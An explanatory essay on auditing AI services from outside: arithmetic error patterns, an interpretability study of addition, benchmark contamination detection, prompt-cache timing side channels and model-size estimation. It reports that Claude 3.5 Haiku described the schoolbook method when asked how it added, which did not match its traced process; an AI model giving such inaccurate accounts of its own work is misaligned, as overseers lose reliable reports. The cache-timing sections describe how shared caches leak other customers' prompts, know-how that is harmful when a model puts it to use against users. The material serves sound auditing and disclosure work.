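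The formula could also help reveal a mixture of strategies. Suppose a service's model has a 5% chance of error in each borderline column, but the service sends half its sums to a calculator that never fails. At 100 digits, it will answer 50% + 0.5 × 36% = 68% correctly. A service that never uses a calculator would have the same accuracy if its chance of error per column were 1.9%. Their accuracy would differ on 300-digit sums, which have about 60 borderline columns. The first service would still get 52% right because half its answers come from the calculator, while the second would fall to 31%. This test assumes that the first service doesn't use the calculator more often for longer numbers.

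### The same model with a code tool

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code. It usually wrote a short Python script to calculate the sum, and its accuracy stayed high as the numbers grew. Both sets of answers came from the same model family and the same kinds of sums, so they provide a useful contrast between tool use and internal computation.

The version with code execution still made some mistakes, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the program's result incorrectly. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a service did the arithmetic without a tool. Steady accuracy from 20 to 100 digits is better evidence of tool use, although a model that adds reliably in its written reasoning could show the same pattern.

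The kind of mistake can also be misleading. Suppose a model writes a program to add 555555 and 123456 but drops the last digit of the second number when copying it. The program correctly calculates 555555 + 12345 = 567,900. Those are the first six digits of 5,679,006, the misaligned sum from the earlier example, so Bie and colleagues' test would classify the answer as a misalignment error, even though the mistake came from copying.

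Longer numbers make it easier to distinguish these two cases. Bie and colleagues required only six matching digits because a model that misaligns two numbers tends to make further mistakes as it continues, whereas an interpreter makes none. If a wrong 30-digit answer equals the exact sum with one digit missing from one of the numbers, a good explanation is that the model miscopied that number into a tool call. If only the first eight digits match that sum, the model probably did the addition itself. An answer that is correct except for one missing or repeated digit suggests that the model miscopied a result. The same mistake can occur when a model copies an answer from its own reasoning, so an auditor still needs other evidence of hidden tool use.

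### Looking inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can check what its error patterns seem to show. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, including two versions of Llama 3, as they solved short problems such as 226 − 68.

To find which components of a model did the arithmetic, the researchers ran it on 21 + 17 and recorded each component's activity. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with the recorded version, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A large change meant that the component mattered. In the smaller Llama model, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the full model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the correct answer.

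Within those parts, about 200 neurons in each of the model's middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in a layer, did most of the arithmetic. Many of them responded to simple numerical patterns. One neuron was most active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range slightly more likely. Others responded when one of the numbers in the problem fell in a certain range. No single neuron identified 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but several of them together made it more likely.

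The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. Applying these heuristics is a form of internal computation, but it is quite unlike the column-by-column method that people learn at school.

The study covers much easier problems than Bie and colleagues' long sums. In the smaller Llama model, each number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model could produce an answer in one step and never had to carry from one token to the next. A model that adds 30-digit numbers must coordinate many tokens and may use a different method.

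In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel pathways that together produced the answer, 95. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but it didn't match the process they had traced. They suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, and had separately learned its own way of doing it.

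Children's reports of their strategies were more useful because Siegler could check them against response times, and they mostly matched. The Anthropic result shows that a language model can give a clear and plausible report that is wrong. An auditor who asks a service how it did a sum may therefore get a description of how people usually do sums rather than the method the model used. Written reasoning is somewhat better evidence if the model produces it before the answer, because the answer can then depend on the written steps.

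### Carry errors without a carry algorithm

Close-carry errors don't fit the explanation that a model adds column by column and sometimes misses a carry at random. Bie and colleagues found that missed carries from columns totalling 10 and false carries from columns totalling 9 were each much more common than any other combination of a wrong digit and a neighbouring column total. If carries were missed at random, the model would also miss them at totals such as 14 and 17. In long random sums, only about 19% of the missed carries would then be at 10, because a column total of exactly 10 accounts for about that share of all carries.

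A rough estimate would explain this better. Language models write the leftmost digit before the digits that determine whether a carry will reach it. The first digit of 462 + 241 depends on whether 62 + 41 reaches 100. The total is 103, so even a small underestimate would lead the model to write 6 instead of 7. For 462 + 295, the total is 62 + 95 = 157, and only a very poor estimate would cause the same mistake. Column totals of 9 and 10 are exactly the cases in which the digits to the right add up to just under or just over the threshold for a carry.

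Bie and colleagues cite a related conclusion by Tanja Baeumel and others, who studied smaller models adding several three-digit numbers and attributed close-carry errors to the models' inability to anticipate carries that pass through several columns. In 462 + 239, for example, the tens digits alone add up to 9, but the 1 carried from the units makes the tens carry as well. A model that looked only one column ahead would miss this second carry.

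An estimation error can also produce the same answer as a forgotten carry. A child who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 writes 85. Suppose a model with two pathways like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly works out that the answer ends in 5 but estimates the total as 89. It would also answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5, although it has no carrying step to forget. Anthropic's researchers did not report this particular mistake, but the example shows why one wrong answer isn't enough to identify the method.

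An auditor can separate the two explanations by choosing sums that all require a carry into the first digit but in which the numbers formed by the remaining digits exceed 100 by different amounts. If the model drops carries at random, it should fail about as often when those numbers total 103 as when they total 157. If it relies on an estimate, it should fail more often near 100. The auditor should keep the length and first digits of the numbers the same, and repeat the test with many different endings in case the model is more accurate on some token combinations than others. A higher failure rate near 100 would be evidence against randomly dropped carries, but it would not distinguish a single estimate from many small heuristics that together work like one.

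## Recognising leaked questions in exams and in AI benchmarks

An auditor can rule out recall by making up new sums, but exam questions are harder to replace. Testing companies give the same question to many candidates, and early candidates can pass it on to later ones. A candidate who has already seen a question may answer it by recall, and the score then overstates their ability. AI benchmarks, the sets of questions that researchers use to compare models, have a similar weakness, because many are public and models train on text from the web.

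When human candidates have seen exam questions in advance, testing researchers call it preknowledge. Invigilators rarely spot it, because the cheating happened before the exam. But computerised exams record how long each answer took, and candidates with preknowledge should be unusually quick and accurate on only the leaked questions.

### How long an answer should take

A raw response time is hard to interpret, because some questions take everyone longer and some candidates are slow throughout. Van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, separates the two influences with a lognormal model:

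log T = β − τ + ε

T is the time a candidate spends on a question, β is the question's time demand and τ is the candidate's speed. The noise, ε, follows a bell curve centred on zero, whose width can vary by question. Because the model uses logarithms, a candidate's speed changes their time by the same proportion on every question. For example, a candidate with τ = 0.1 takes about 90% of the typical time (e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90).

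Comparing total times without this separation can mislead. Van der Linden describes an adaptive test that gave harder questions to abler candidates. These questions tended to take longer, so the abler candidates spent more time on the test, even though ability and speed were unrelated. In *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, he applied the model to an adaptive aptitude test from the US armed services.

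Suppose a candidate answers 20 questions, and the testing company has found four of them on a website. On the other 16, the candidate gets 9 right and works at a speed of τ = 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on every question. These are the times on the leaked questions:

| Leaked question | Typical time | Expected for this candidate | Actual time | Difference in log time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
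| A | 60 s | 54 s | 20 s | −1.00 |
| B | 90 s | 81 s | 25 s | −1.18 |
| C | 120 s | 109 s | 30 s | −1.29 |
| D | 75 s | 68 s | 30 s | −0.82 |

The average difference is −1.07, so the candidate took about a third of the expected time. For an honest candidate, the average of four such differences would have a standard deviation of 0.25, or 0.28 after allowing for the uncertainty in a speed estimated from only 16 answers. The candidate was therefore 3.8 standard deviations faster than expected, which would happen to an honest candidate about once in 16,000 times.

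The candidate also got all four leaked questions right. Someone who gets 9 out of 16 right elsewhere would do that about 10% of the time, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of a leak. But the four correct answers make rapid guessing an unlikely explanation for the speed, because a candidate who picked at random from four options would get all four right once in 256 times.

The model assumes that each candidate works at a constant speed. But someone who has just revised geometry might answer four geometry questions quickly and accurately without having seen any of them before. *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability* (2018) notes that one speed per person may not be enough to explain the response times, in which case the model needs several speeds for each person.

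It also matters that the company knew which questions had leaked, because the four quickest of an honest candidate's 20 answers will be about 1.3 standard deviations fast on average by luck. A company that searched for suspiciously quick answers would therefore always find some. Kasli, Zopluoglu and Toton (2023), in *A Deterministic Gated Lognormal Response Time Model*, found that how well their detection method performed depended heavily on specifying the leaked questions correctly. *Speed Difference Detection Based on Response Time Data* uses newer statistics, but it also compares each person's speed on flagged questions with their speed on the rest.

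### An experiment with a deliberate leak

Testing companies seldom know for certain who cheated on a real exam. Researchers at the University of Virginia created a leak themselves, so they knew which students had seen the questions. They gave 93 students a 25-question mathematics test from the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Thirty students had first studied 12 of the questions for 20 minutes, and another 30 had studied the same questions with the correct answers marked.

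| Group | Correct, of 12 leaked | Time per leaked question | Correct, of 13 others | Time per other question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | 7.7 | 77 s | 6.9 | 98 s |
| Questions only | 8.6 | 33 s | 7.1 | 104 s |
| Questions and answers | 11.3 | 20 s | 7.4 | 124 s |

Students who had seen the questions but not the answers beforehand took less than half as long on them as the control group, but got only one more right on average. They had probably worked out their own answers while studying and then remembered them. Unusual speed can therefore show that someone has seen a question before, but not that they had the official answer.

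The researchers compared the logarithm of each response time with the logarithms for control students who had the same result, right or wrong, on the same question. A clustering program then divided the 70 students with complete data into two groups, without information about who had seen the questions. One group contained 44 of the 46 students with preknowledge and no one else. That is a detection rate of 96% with no false alarms, but with only 24 control students, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12% (95% confidence).

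Real exams are less favourable for detecting preknowledge than this study, in which about two-thirds of the students had preknowledge of nearly half the test and the researchers knew who was in the control group. When the researchers compared answers with those of all students instead of the control group, the number of unusually fast answers fell from 521 to 57, because so many students had been fast that their speed looked normal.

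False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes an older method that used answers but not response times. On a test where 15 of the 28 questions had leaked, it caught 80% of cheaters with a false-alarm rate of 3%. If 100 of 10,000 candidates had cheated, a method with these rates would flag 80 of them and 297 honest candidates.

Studies of live exams tend to flag very few people. In *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*, Qian, Staniewska and colleagues (2016) estimated normal response times from an early sample of candidates and looked for anomalies among later ones. They flagged 2 of 1,172 candidates and 2 of 111 questions in one exam, and none in another. Without ground truth, they couldn't tell whether the two candidates had cheated or how many others they had missed.

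### Nine software bugs, five attempts at each

The equivalent problem in AI is benchmark contamination, in which a model's training data included the test questions, often with their answers. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, is an obvious candidate. It consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, the model writes a patch, which lists the lines of code to change, and automated tests check whether the patch works. The projects' developers have already published their own patches, so a model may have read them in training.

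In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) looked for signs of recall by giving Claude Opus 4.6 nine of these problems, each in five separate sessions. Song assumed that a recalled patch would be the same every time, while a reasoned one would vary. The model received the same bug report in each session and could not see its earlier attempts. Song set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, to zero, though answers can still vary at that setting because of how servers process requests.

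Half of each problem's contamination score depended on how closely its five patches resembled the official one, 30% on how similar the five were to one another, and 20% on how little their resemblance to the official patch varied. Song classed the three problems that scored at least 0.6 as contaminated and the other six as genuine. With five attempts at each, that made 15 contaminated trials and 30 genuine ones.

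Two of the three contaminated problems came from Django, a web framework. For each, the model wrote the same patch five times, byte for byte, and the patch matched the official one closely or exactly. According to Song, these patches could be applied to the code even though the model had not been shown the repository. This is good evidence of recall, because a patch normally includes unchanged lines around the edit, and the model would have to know those lines. But the model may have remembered Django's code rather than the fix.

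The third problem is less convincing evidence of contamination. The model again wrote nearly the same patch every time, but it barely resembled the official one. Song inferred that the model had memorised a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion, but did not identify a source. Under this scoring formula, five identical patches receive 0.5 even if they share nothing with the official patch. A bug with one obvious fix could therefore come close to the threshold without any contamination.

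Song reports perfect separation between the two groups, with a 1.2% probability of getting it by chance. This is circular, because the score determined which group each problem belonged to. Before the experiment, Song had suspected three problems because of reports about other models, and one of these turned out to look genuine. With the original labels, chance would produce a ranking at least this favourable about 5% of the time.

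### Was the model fast because it remembered?

Contaminated trials took 5.77 seconds on average and genuine ones took 18.45. Song took this as independent support for recall. But the contaminated replies were also much shorter, and a model takes less time to write a short reply.

The straight line that best fits the averages for the nine problems is 1.8 seconds plus 13.5 milliseconds per token. It uses no information about which problems were contaminated, yet it predicts the average time of both groups almost exactly:

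| Song's verdict | Problems | Average tokens | Average time | Time predicted from tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 3 | 294 | 5.77 s | 5.8 s |
| Genuine | 6 | 1,232 | 18.45 s | 18.4 s |

Time and token count have a correlation of 0.995, so the times add almost nothing once we know the token counts. A line fitted only to the six genuine problems predicts about 4 seconds for the contaminated ones, so the contaminated ones were, if anything, slow for their length. This estimate is rough because it rests on only six problems.

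People are often faster when they remember an answer than when they work it out. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token either way, so recall saves time mainly by shortening the reply. Speculative decoding may be an exception, since a draft is more likely to be right when the text is predictable, but this applies to ordinary boilerplate code as well as to remembered answers.

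The model's replies in Song's study were shorter because it went straight to the patch instead of analysing the problem first. It may have remembered the patch, or the bug may have been easy. Song chose the control problems partly because models usually failed on them. In full tests, the model solved the two Django problems in all ten attempts and the other seven problems in none of 35. The bug report can also contain the fix. Song cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, which found that about a third of successful patches involved solutions already present in the report or its comments. A model could copy such a fix quickly, and identically each time, without having seen it in training.

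The 45 trials are also closer to nine observations than to 45, because five attempts at one bug show only how consistently the model handles that bug. Song labelled a reply as having no reasoning if it started with the patch and contained fewer than 300 tokens. Song reports that this rule classified every trial correctly, but replies to the third contaminated problem averaged 473 tokens, so they can't all have been under the 300-token limit.

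A better test would estimate how long a reply each bug requires, as the lognormal model estimates how much time each exam question takes. Models that finished training before the official patch appeared could serve as the control group. Different bugs may be hard for older models, though, so an auditor would need several models and many bugs.

### Changing the question

Errors can show whether a model recalled or computed an answer when response times cannot. Suppose a benchmark question is how many handshakes take place if 12 people each shake hands with everyone else once. The answer is 12 × 11 / 2 = 66. If an auditor changes 12 to 13, the answer becomes 78. A model that still answers 66 has probably recalled the original answer, particularly if it also gives the original answers to many other altered questions.

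When a question's numbers are changed, a fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of a leak than a repeat of the old answers, because the new numbers can make the question harder. Nwadike and colleagues recount that in 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues reduced the effect of memorised questions by replacing a fixed set of school mathematics problems with many controlled variants. Having many variants also helps an auditor check that the original numbers were not unusually easy.

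Rewording a problem tests whether a model depends on the original wording. Nwadike and colleagues use "memorisation" for near-exact reproduction of text, which usually fails if the wording changes much. A model that solves a problem only in its original wording may have memorised it in this sense. But models also learn facts in forms that survive paraphrasing, so a model that solves the reworded problem may still be recalling the answer.

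Fresh problems avoid this difficulty, because neither their answers nor close copies should be in the training data. The auditor needs plenty of them, and they have to be about as hard as the old ones, perhaps judged by the success rates of people or of models that predate both sets. If a model solves 24 of 30 old problems and 19 of 30 fresh ones, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time by chance. If it solves 240 of 300 old problems and 190 of 300 fresh ones, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

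An auditor can also check whether a model knows details that are not in the question. Song cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues (2025) on SWE-bench, in which models identified file paths correctly up to 76% of the time. For files from outside the benchmark, they were right up to 53% of the time, so they could often find the right file without having seen the benchmark. On these figures, one correct path has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 (0.76 / 0.53). Even many correct paths might show only that the model knew the project well.

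Mistakes in the answer key can be more revealing. People who steal exam questions often write their own answer keys, and testing companies look for candidates who reproduce the errors in them. Benchmarks also contain wrong official answers. A model that repeatedly gives these answers has likely seen the key, unless they are mistakes a model would naturally make. Typing errors are the best evidence because nobody could arrive at them by attempting the problem.

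### How further training hides contamination

Researchers have also built detectors that use the probabilities a model assigns to text, on the theory that it will assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Outside auditors often can't get these probabilities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models and showed, in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, that the detectors work poorly on reasoning models even when the probabilities are available.

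The researchers took six benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and science problems, and randomly split each in half. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on one half together with worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The other half served as unseen questions of similar difficulty. They then continued with reinforcement learning on other problems, rewarding the model for correct answers. In a second experiment, they started with four models that could already reason and trained them on benchmark questions and solutions as the last step.

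The table shows the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen seen question higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | What it examines | Small model, before reinforcement learning | Small model, after reinforcement learning | Reasoning models contaminated last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Probabilities compared with a reference model's | 89.1% | 80.1% | 60.4% |
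| Loss | Average probability of the text | 75.5% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Max-K% | Probabilities of the most predictable tokens | 69.8% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| CDD | Similarity of repeated answers | 55.8% | 55.3% | 52.0% |

CDD, which relies on much the same idea as Song's repeated sessions, was barely better than guessing throughout. This suggests that varied answers are poor evidence that a model hasn't seen a question, though it doesn't invalidate Song's two clear cases, since the tasks and models differ.

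The small model still benefited from the leaked questions even as the evidence of contamination faded. Contamination had raised its average score from 38.4% to 47.2%. After reinforcement learning on clean problems, it still scored 45.6%, about five percentage points more than the 40.5% scored by a model that had gone through the same stages without contamination.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change a model. They argue that clipped updates raise the model's confidence more on unseen questions than on seen ones, which narrows the gap that detectors look for. Without clipping, the Loss detector still achieved 73.3%, compared with 61.3% with it. Further ordinary training on clean examples didn't hide the contamination either, so extra training alone can't explain the result.

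The reasoning models contaminated last became more confident on both seen and unseen questions. The average score of one, based on Llama, rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models learn how to solve the problems instead of memorising solutions, and apply this to similar questions. The researchers recommend that developers release intermediate versions of their models, so that others can look for contamination before later training obscures it.

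These were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers contaminated them deliberately, so the exact figures may not carry over to the much larger leading commercial models. But the leading developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, so an auditor shouldn't treat a negative result from one of these detectors as evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

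### When recall and reasoning mix

Song suggests that contamination is binary, meaning that a model either recalls a solution completely or reasons without it. Three contaminated problems are too few to support this, and one answer can combine recall and reasoning in several ways. In the handshake problem, for example, a model might remember the formula n(n − 1)/2 and then calculate with the new number. It would pass the altered-number test despite having seen the original solution.

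Recall could still improve the model's score. Suppose a harder problem requires three steps, and the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right by reasoning. It will solve 0.8³, or 51%, of such problems. If it remembers the first step from a leaked solution, it will solve 0.8², or 64%. It would keep that advantage if the numbers in a problem changed but the first step stayed the same. On new problems that need a different first step, its score would drop by 13 points.

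The boundary between recall and skill is unclear. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems with one that has seen 10,000. Given a problem neither has seen, the first may have to reason through it, while the second may complete a familiar pattern. People who practise for an exam with old papers benefit in a similar way, and testing companies don't usually count that as cheating.

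A model can also recall the final answer and still write out a solution that leads to it, so the reply would be as long and slow as a genuine attempt. An auditor could look for this by restricting the model's reasoning. Suppose the model solves 80% of old problems and 75% of fresh ones with full reasoning, but only 65% of the old and 30% of the fresh when it has to answer at once. The gap grows from 5 points to 35, which suggests the model can recall many of the old answers. The wider gap doesn't show whether the model relied on those answers when it had time to reason. Some services also no longer let users turn reasoning off.

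## Detecting stored prompts from response times

Response times were little help in detecting memorised benchmark answers, but they work much better for detecting stored prompts. Many services save the results of processing a prompt on their servers for minutes or hours. A later prompt with the same beginning then gets a faster reply, which an auditor can detect from the time to first token.

### What the service stores

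While a model processes a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for each token, called key-value states, which it uses to process later tokens. Prompt caching saves these states so that when a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the service can load them and the model processes only the rest. OpenAI explains that the beginning must match exactly, so changing an early word makes everything stored after it unusable. A request is called a cache hit if its beginning is already stored and a cache miss if not.

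On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI stores the beginning of a prompt only if that beginning is at least 1,024 tokens long, and keeps it for at least 30 minutes by default. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes for Claude. Neither company's prompt cache stores answers, so the model still generates a new reply each time.

A cache hit therefore doesn't show how the model produced its answer, but it can distort tests meant to find out. Suppose an auditor sends the same sum 100 times, each time after 3,000 tokens of instructions. The first reply may start later than the other 99 because the model had to process the instructions only once. A 30-digit sum sent alone is too short to cause this problem on OpenAI's newer models.

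Caching becomes a privacy risk when different customers share a cache. Someone who guesses how another customer's prompt begins could send the same text, and a fast reply would suggest that somebody had recently sent that text.

### An audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for caching. To produce a likely cache hit, they sent a prompt to fill the cache, then timed another prompt with the same beginning. This could still miss if the service sent the second request to a different machine or had already deleted the stored states. To produce a certain miss, they timed a new random prompt. Two random strings of even 20 letters match less than once in 10^28 attempts, so nobody else could have stored it.

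The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind and sent the requests in random order. They compared the results with a one-sided test based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the measure of fit from the visual-search study. One-sided means that the test counts only gaps in which the likely hits are ahead. If caching makes no difference, the probability of a gap of at least D, with n timings of each kind, is approximately

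p ≈ e^(−nD²)

Gu and colleagues required p to be below 10⁻⁸. With 250 timings of each kind, this means the shares of likely hits and misses answered within some time limit must differ by about 27 percentage points. For example, 60% of the likely hits but only 33% of the misses might have received a reply within half a second. This threshold makes false alarms from chance almost impossible, whereas at the usual 5% level, testing 17 providers that don't cache prompts would produce nearly one on average.

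To find out who shared a cache, the researchers varied which account filled it and which sent the timed request. They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared a cache across all their customers.

Some providers had published their caching policies, so the researchers could check some of the audit's results against them. The audit did not detect caching at DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had documented that it cached prompts. A negative result from this test is therefore much weaker evidence than a positive one.

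### What a shared beginning reveals about a model

Gu and colleagues also used the cache to learn about the unpublished design of an OpenAI embedding model. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that software can compare with the lists for other texts.

The question was which kind of Transformer the model was. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, let each token draw on information from other tokens. In a decoder-only Transformer, a token draws only on the tokens before it, while in an encoder it also draws on those after it.

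The texts "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank raised its flood wall" share their first four words. A decoder-only model computes the same states for those words in both texts, so it can reuse them. In an encoder, the states for "bank" depend on how the sentence ends, so the states stored for the first text can't be reused for the second.

OpenAI's model responded faster to texts that shared only their beginning with an earlier text. An encoder would be unlikely to do that, so the researchers inferred that the model was a decoder-only Transformer. Repeating whole texts would not have distinguished the two designs, because a service can store the output for an identical text with either.

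### Why the inference works

Gu and colleagues created their own cache hits and misses instead of looking for natural examples. Siegler had to sort children's answers by the strategies the children had chosen, and Song compared software bugs that differed in difficulty and in the length of the model's reply. A cache auditor can make both kinds of prompt equally long and equally meaningless, send them in random order, and limit the reply to one token so that differences in writing time don't matter.

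The auditor also knows that a hit shortens prompt reading and should not affect the network delay or the queue, so it is reasonable to assume selective influence. The auditor can predict that a hit will make the reply faster, and roughly by how much, since a longer stored beginning should save more time. A rival explanation would have to account for why random text gets a faster reply only when someone has just sent the same text.

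### How many requests an auditor needs

An auditor who plans to compare two average response times can estimate the number of requests of each kind from

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

Here δ is the difference the auditor wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the times within each kind. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means the test will detect a real difference of size δ 80% of the time. For a difference of 100 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, n is 2 × 7.85 × 4, or about 63.

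| Difference to detect | Standard deviation | Requests of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 200 ms | 63 |
| 50 ms | 200 ms | 252 |
| 25 ms | 200 ms | 1,005 |
| 10 ms | 200 ms | 6,280 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of requests needed, and a stricter threshold also increases it. With a one-sided test at 10⁻⁸, 5.61 replaces 1.96 and the first row becomes 334. Gu and colleagues' test would probably miss this 100-millisecond difference with 250 timings of each kind. If the times followed bell curves, the difference would produce a gap of only about 20 percentage points, but the test requires 27.

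Server load can change these numbers a lot. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured hits and misses on a live server while its ordinary users were sending requests. The average difference between hits and misses was 0.78 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.21 when two programs sent extra requests. By the formula above, an auditor would need 26 requests of each kind in the first case and 353 in the second. Four or eight programs did not weaken the signal further by a statistically detectable amount, so even modest extra traffic can spoil a test that works on a quiet server.

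An auditor can reduce the number of requests needed by using longer prompts. Doubling the length of the stored beginning should roughly double the time saved, which cuts the number of requests needed to about a quarter. The auditor can also reduce the number by sending a hit and a miss moments apart and subtracting one time from the other. If half the variance comes from changes in load that affect both requests equally, the requirement in the first row of the table falls from 63 requests of each kind to 32 pairs.

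The formula is only a guide because the auditor doesn't know the standard deviation before starting, and a few very slow replies can greatly increase it. A short pilot run, preferably at the same time of day as the full test, gives an estimate.

### What providers changed

At least five providers made changes after the audit by Gu and colleagues. Fireworks had shared its cache across all customers. Its *Prompt caching* now describes separate caches for each account on its shared servers and gives timing attacks as one reason. A customer with a dedicated deployment still gets a single cache for all its requests by default, but can add a key to separate its users.

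OpenAI now rules out sharing stored prompts between organisations. Anthropic does the same, and on its own platform it also keeps each workspace's stored prompts separate. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, it separates them only by organisation.

Some researchers have proposed keeping a shared cache and delaying hits until they look like misses. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, show that the delay doesn't fully hide hits, because a hit still saves the server work and requests waiting behind it can finish earlier. Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for groups of users who need to be isolated from each other.

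### When many customers share one account

Separating caches by account protects customers only if they have separate accounts. OpenRouter relays its customers' requests to many companies' models, normally using its own credentials, so a provider may treat all those customers as one organisation. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether OpenRouter's customers shared a cache.

Fahey chose three providers that promised isolation and tested one model from each in November and December 2025. The prompts were 4,096 tokens of random letters. In each round, Fahey timed a new prompt, which counted as a miss, then had a simulated victim send a different prompt, and then timed a third prompt that shared its first 3,891 tokens with the victim's. Fahey ran 250 rounds for each arrangement, looked for timing differences, and checked how many stored tokens the provider reported using.

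The table shows the results when the victim and the tester used different accounts.

| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter's credentials | OpenRouter with customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Hits in 100% of requests with a reported count | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Faster replies (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Reported hits in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

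The pattern suggests that the shared credentials caused the problem. Requests in the last column also went through OpenRouter, but they reached the provider under each customer's own account. The comparison also addresses a weakness in Fahey's procedure, which always timed the miss first, whereas Gu and colleagues randomised the order. If the order alone had made the later request faster, the same difference should have appeared with customers' own keys.

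The evidence is strongest for Groq and Fireworks. At Groq, an auditor using only response times would have missed the sharing. Every reported token count showed a hit, but the average reply was only 31 milliseconds faster and the p-value was 0.002, far above Fahey's threshold of 10⁻⁸.

OpenAI's 4.8% hit rate amounts to 12 hits in 250 requests, well short of Fahey's rule for detecting caching from token counts, which required hits in more than half of the requests. But the prompts were random, so even a few genuine hits between customers would mean that the isolation was incomplete. The timing test could hardly have detected them, because even if all 12 hits had been faster than every miss, the gap would have been about 5 percentage points, and the test needed nearly 28.

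Two of the Groq results need careful interpretation. When a single account accessed Groq directly, likely hits took 0.77 seconds on average and misses took 0.46. Fahey counts this significant difference as a detection, but caching should make hits faster than misses. The token counts are better evidence of caching here. Fahey also states that the p-values for direct access from different accounts were all at least 0.13, but the detailed results list 0.008 for Groq. Groq reported no hits in that test, and even if accounts shared no cache, about 5% of studies with six comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low by chance.

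Reported token counts are also imperfect evidence of whether a service reused stored states. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* explains that changing the key that separates a customer's users can produce a reported miss even when the stored states were physically available. It also warns that charging the lower price for stored tokens doesn't guarantee that the service reused the states or replied faster. The counts are primarily a billing record, so it is worth collecting timings too.

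Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey gave it access. OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* explains how the relay tries to send a customer's requests to the same provider so that cache hits are more likely, but it does not say whether customers share a cache. OpenAI now suggests that companies give each of their users a separate key to help prevent this kind of probing, and a relay could do the same.

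### Estimating a model's size

A cache audit compares a service with itself under two conditions, but estimating a model's size requires comparing it with other models and gives much less precise results. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called NightVision, which estimates a model's number of layers, total number of parameters, and width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. The method uses the response time and the probability that the service reports for each token it returns.

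The probabilities provide an estimate of the model's width. Before choosing a token, the model converts its internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the width were 2, the scores for any prompt would be a weighted sum of the same two lists. With a width of 4,096, there are up to 4,096 such lists. We can therefore estimate the width by counting the independent patterns in a large table of scores.

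Earlier methods filled in this table using a setting that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, but many providers have since restricted it. Ellis and colleagues assume that an auditor sees only the probability of the one token the model picked. They use 20,000 prompts made of five unusual characters, after which almost any token might come next, and sample each prompt up to a million times. They then discard prompts and tokens until the remaining table has no gaps. Rounding errors make every row look slightly different, so they have to estimate where the real patterns end and the noise begins.

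Response times reveal the number of layers. The auditor sends long prompts and asks for very little output, so that reading takes up most of the time. Ellis and colleagues model the time as

T ≈ α + β × L × ℓ² × d

where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt and d is the width. They find α and β by timing open models whose layers and width they know, and then solve for L. With the typical proportions of a Llama model and a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of parameters is roughly

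P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

A model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 would have about 8 billion parameters.

The researchers tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of model width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, its estimates of the number of layers and the total number of parameters were each off by about 50% on average, even when the researchers supplied the true width. For smaller models, these errors often exceeded 100%.

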